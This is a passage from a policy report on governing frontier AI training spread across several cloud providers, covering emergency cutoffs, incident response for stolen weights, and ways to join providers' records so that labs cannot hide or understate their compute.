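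The Pentagon case shows that this protection is limited, because three American cloud providers that all want military contracts are vulnerable to the same threat. Using a foreign provider or its own data centre would make a lab more independent of the government, but would also weaken a legitimate government order the most.

The power to cut off a developer through its cloud providers is valuable if a model is helping with a serious attack and the developer won't act. A few hours' delay could matter in that case, and the cutoff would fail if even one provider kept serving the model. Using several providers slows a justified order as much as an abusive one. Requiring evidence, a clear legal standard and quick court review would do more to separate justified orders from abusive ones.

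Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework of this kind. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for remedies proportionate to the problem. On a cloud, these could include blocking one feature or suspending certain accounts, if every provider that sold the model could apply the same restriction.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A developer using several clouds would need a shutdown method that worked on all of them. The requirement would help least with a developer that refused to use that method, so a government might still want the power to order cloud providers to cut the developer off.

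### Responding to an incident on several clouds

A developer may also need to shut down its own model after a theft or a dangerous malfunction. Removing the model from sale stops customers' requests but leaves the weights where they are. Cancelling the decryption key stops new machines from loading the weights, but machines that have already loaded them hold readable copies until someone clears their memory or switches them off. The developer must also find stored copies and old checkpoints. In June, AWS said it had revoked access, but that doesn't establish whether it deleted any weights.

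An attacker gains time when a lab responds more slowly at one cloud provider than at the others. If the lab cancels stolen credentials within ten minutes at two providers but needs six hours at the third, an attacker there could have long enough to copy the model. The lab can shorten this delay by preparing and practising the commands for each cloud in advance.

Shutting down a machine too quickly can destroy evidence, because switching it off erases its memory. The lab may want to cut the machine's network connections, then copy its memory before shutting it down. On rented hardware, the lab may need the provider's help, and each provider may have a different procedure.

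Investigators then have to combine the logs, but the same employee may have a different account name on each cloud, and clocks or time zones may differ. In the June withdrawal, for example, Anthropic dated the letter's arrival to 12 June in Eastern time, while Pingoru's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) dates AWS's notice to 13 June in UTC. Someone who compared the dates without converting them would think AWS had waited until the next day.

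Records can also expire. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If an attacker had started 45 days before anyone noticed, records from the first 15 days might be gone. AWS (2026) says the newer Fable 5.1 has extra retention and review rules wherever it is sold, which should reduce differences between clouds. AWS and Anthropic have also built a system that will let eligible customers keep this data in a cloud environment they control. This is better for customers' privacy, but investigators may have to request records from one more party.

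Providers must also be able to verify emergency requests. An attacker who has taken over a lab's administrator account could ask a provider to ignore the alarm, or could shut the model down everywhere to cause an outage. The lab and each provider therefore need to agree in advance on who may request a shutdown and how to confirm the request without relying on the lab's cloud accounts.

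## How could the providers' separate records be joined?

The lab in the earlier example used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to make one model. Provider A supplied 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training, provider B supplied 1.2 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, and provider C supplied 0.8 × 10²⁶ for synthetic data. If the lab wanted a government to believe that the total was smaller, it could claim that A supplied only 2.0 × 10²⁶, leave B out of its report, or say that it used B's machines only to answer customers' requests.

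None of the three providers could expose all these lies alone, because each has only its own records. The table compares four ways of joining the records. Its entries are inferences from what each party would know.

| Design | Who learns the total | Exposes a false figure for A? | Exposes the missing B? | Exposes false label on B's work? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab files a total and providers confirm their shares | Government | If the chip-hours are wrong | Only if the government asks every provider | No | A duty on providers to answer |
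| Providers report under one developer identifier | Government | If the chip-hours are wrong | Yes | No | A reporting law and a shared identifier |
| Providers exchange data | Providers | Only if they also see the lab's claim | Yes, among providers | Sometimes | Antitrust guidance and an agreed method |
| Chips or clusters sign usage records | Whoever may read the records | Yes | If a registry lists B's chips | If records identify the model | Tamper-resistant meters |

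### Confirming the lab's figure

The simplest design needs only a few letters for each model. The lab files a total broken down by provider, and each provider confirms its own part without learning the others' figures. A lab could do this voluntarily by permitting its providers to respond. The EU already receives a total but no confirmation from providers, while the American states receive neither.

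Providers can confirm chip-hours much better than FLOP. A's share, 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, takes about 115,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or 248 million chip-hours. If the lab claimed only 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the chip-hours A billed would still fit the claim at about 23% utilisation, which is low but believable. Governments should therefore ask for chip-hours and utilisation as well as FLOP, so that a lab has to keep all three consistent.

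Confirmation fails completely if the lab doesn't mention B, because nobody then asks B about the lab. A government could fix this by asking every large provider whether it hosted the lab, so that B would also have to lie to keep the arrangement hidden.

### Reporting under one identifier

If providers report directly to the government, the government can find B without the lab's help. But it has to recognise that A, B and C have the same customer, so Egan and Heim suggest collecting a unique identifier such as a tax number.

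Providers would have to report customers well below the legal threshold. If the lab divided its 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly among six providers, none would reach 10²⁶. But if every provider reported customers above 10²⁵ FLOP, all six would report the lab, and it would need more than 50 providers to avoid being reported. The lower limit would also cover many customers who only serve models or train small ones.

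A shared identifier still doesn't show which jobs belong to which model. Providers could attach a model number to each job, but they would have to get the number from the lab.

Subletting can also cause chip-hours to be reported twice or not at all. When a lab uses chips that Microsoft rents from another company, Microsoft and the chips' owner might both report the usage, or each might expect the other to. To prevent this, the company that has the lab's contract could report the usage, and the chips' owner could report only which company it leased the chips to.

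In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate audits of how much computing cloud providers supply to customers as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. The US has no system for accrediting outside auditors to do this work. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that chip exporters could avoid scrutiny by failing to flag customers who cross a reporting threshold, and suggest comparing exporters' reports with shipment records. Comparing cloud providers' reports with shipment records would help too. For example, a provider that received 200,000 chips and reported work on only 120,000 would have to account for the rest.

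The legal basis is weak in the United States. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, though the Commerce Department could add cloud restrictions to a chip export licence. At the end of November, Nvidia said it was implementing new Commerce rules on remote access to chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Export rules are poorly suited to collecting totals from a domestic lab's American providers.

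### Exchanging data between providers

Egan and Heim suggest that providers use private set intersection to find customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their customer lists. In one common version, each provider converts a customer's identifier *x* into a number *H*(*x*), then raises it to a secret power, *a* for one provider and *b* for the other. They swap the results and each applies its own power to the other's list. A shared customer produces the same number on both lists, because

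(*H*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ

The providers use a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret powers.

The providers can then add up the customer's usage without revealing their individual shares. For example, provider A could pick a secret random number, 41.7, add its own share of the usage, 3.0, and send 44.7 to provider B. B adds its 1.2 and sends 45.9 to provider C, which adds its 0.8 and returns 46.7 to A. A subtracts 41.7 to get the total, 5.0. B and C can't work out anyone's share from the numbers they receive, and A learns only that the other two supplied 2.0 between them. With only two providers, one that knew the total could subtract its own share to find the other's.

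Providers also measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters. Heim and colleagues suggest using these measurements to help judge whether outside machines took part in a training run. Suppose a two-terabyte file left A and a file of the same size reached B an hour later. A single match like this would prove little, because labs also copy finished weights to the site that serves them. If new weights were transferred repeatedly, the claim that B only served customers would be much less convincing.

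This design harms labs' business the most, because it gives their usage figures to companies that compete with them. US antitrust law may also restrict such exchanges. Egan and Heim note that federal agencies have said well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they want similar guidance for computing. But a customer's usage reveals far more about competitors' business than a hacker's internet address does. A government also learns nothing from the exchange unless the providers have to report what they find.

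### Signed usage records

Signed readings from chips, as in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, could also support claims about what a lab did not do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* describes how a developer could use signed receipts to prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. The developer would supply a receipt for every job in its data centres, show that none contributed to such a run, and show that the jobs add up to the data centres' total capacity. In practice, the sum would have to allow for idle and inefficient chips.

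Applying this to rented machines would make B hard to hide. If the lab withheld B's receipts, B's accounts would have a gap equal to about 46,000 H100s running for 90 days.

Receipts could also link jobs to a model if they included a hash of the weights before and after each job. If B's first hash matched A's last one, a government would know, without seeing the weights, that B had continued the same model. The hashes would also help distinguish training from serving, because only training would change them. A site that only produced attempts for reinforcement learning would be harder to classify, though its hash would change whenever updated weights arrived.

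The secure meters this requires don't exist yet. Nvidia's H100 counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

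*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also examines devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and taps on the network between them. Some of these could work with existing chips. But the paper concludes that people will probably be able to get around both kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress.

Google and Amazon design some of the chips they rent out. For those chips, they would be using their own signatures to certify their own records about their customers, so someone else would have to inspect the chip designs.

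### What banks do, and what it costs

Banks already use versions of two of these designs. US banks report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which can compare several banks' reports about the same customer. The 2001 PATRIOT Act also lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules.

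Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. FinCEN's own budget for 2024 was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. These figures measure the resources spent on fighting all financial crime. They don't measure how much structuring the system catches, which is hard to determine because successful structuring doesn't appear in the reports.

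The history gives firmer evidence that reporting duties need enforcement, since few banks complied before the 1985 penalty. Shell companies remain a problem. Egan and Heim expected help from a register of companies' real owners, due in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. An unknown AI developer could likewise use a different shell company at each cloud, and a shared identifier would not link its records unless the providers found out who owned those companies.

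Overseeing clouds should be much cheaper than overseeing banks because there are far fewer of them. The technology blog Interconnected contrasts more than 4,000 US banks with the handful of clouds that matter for AI. Very large customers are also few enough that a government could investigate each one by hand. But having so few makes trade secrets harder to protect. A report of 115,000 chips running for three months could identify the lab even without its name. Interconnected also warns that reporting duties would favour the largest clouds, which already have compliance departments. If smaller clouds left the market, labs would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

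International coordination matters if B is in another country. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and its members put its 40 recommendations into national law. The task force also publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards. The Egmont Group, a separate body, connects 166 national financial intelligence units.

Heim and colleagues propose a similar body for computing but expect less agreement among governments, because most want to stop terrorist financing, while some might relax computing rules to attract data centres. They suggest giving countries access to advanced chips only if they join. A provider could also report to the government of its customer's home country, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

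### Are several providers independent witnesses?

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to help it file false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. Such collusion could be harder if the lab uses several providers.

But A, B and C don't witness the same events. A can't contradict a false report from B, because A saw only the pre-training. Suppose each provider has a 10% chance of agreeing to hide its share, independently of the others. The figure is illustrative, and the table compares the three-provider split with a single provider doing all the work:

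| | One provider | Three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some computation stays hidden | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that the reported total falls below 10²⁶ FLOP | 10% | 1% |
| Average amount hidden | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |

With three providers, the lab is more likely to find one willing to lie. But it can get below the threshold only if both A and B agree to lie, since hiding either share alone would leave at least 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using separate providers therefore protects much more against a lab hiding a frontier model altogether than against it understating the model's size.

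The 1% figure holds only if each provider's decision to lie is independent of the others', which is doubtful for Anthropic. Amazon and Google own stakes in the company, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. All three also earn money by selling Claude. If a shared interest led all the providers to lie in 5% of cases, the chance of hiding the run would be at least 5%, however many providers the lab used.

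But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also compete with Anthropic and could benefit from its troubles, so they have less reason to protect it and more reason to exaggerate a problem. Amazon's part in the June 2026 dispute over Fable shows that an investor may still produce evidence against a lab. Some analysts suspected commercial motives, which shows why a government should check such evidence. But the dispute concerned a model's behaviour, so it is weak evidence about how Amazon would handle its computing records.

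Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny of closely linked companies, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful when a lab leaves out a provider. Baker and colleagues list data-centre, finance and procurement staff among the people who might know about undeclared computing. To hide B, the lab would need many of these people at both companies to stay silent.

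### What registries could check

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on computing use, and only two include customer checks by compute providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year.

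A chip registry would help a government find providers that a lab hadn't mentioned. It would show who was using the chips only if it also recorded tenants, which matters when a finance company owns the machines, as in Anthropic's Broadcom deal.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI research that traced more than three quarters of about 20 million AI chips to an owner. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips still have no known owner. B's share of the run needs only about 46,000, so all of B's chips could be among them.

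Someone also has to check that the registry is accurate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* proposes that inspectors compare its entries with factory logs, customs documents and cloud companies' purchase and deployment data. Inspectors can also be deceived during physical visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

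A trusted server can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

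Nvidia will require some overseas AI clouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. CBS News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while the example training run would need about 191,000.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips that leave the United States. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Neither measure would show how much computing a lab used at American data centres.

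### Inspectors at the sites and evaluators inside the lab

International inspectors could join the records by visiting every provider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, calls for continuous checks of chip use at declared sites. If inspectors couldn't rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. One set of rules would cover A, B and C, but the checks would be very intrusive for clouds with thousands of other customers. Inspectors would also still have to find undeclared sites.

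Outside evaluators working inside a lab could ask researchers how they made a model and compare the answers with internal records, which might reveal that B's work was training. They could also use the lab's accounts to download usage figures directly from each provider. But they couldn't inspect B's machines without B's permission, and they might never learn about an account that the lab hid from them.

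Evaluators could get around this by checking the lab's payments. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, B's share of the run would cost about $200 million. An evaluator who could see all the lab's spending should notice a payment that large to a provider missing from the lab's report. To hide it, the lab would have to pay through another company, disguise the payment, or receive the computing as part of an investment. Evaluators would therefore need access to the lab's financing agreements and its affiliates' accounts as well as its training records.
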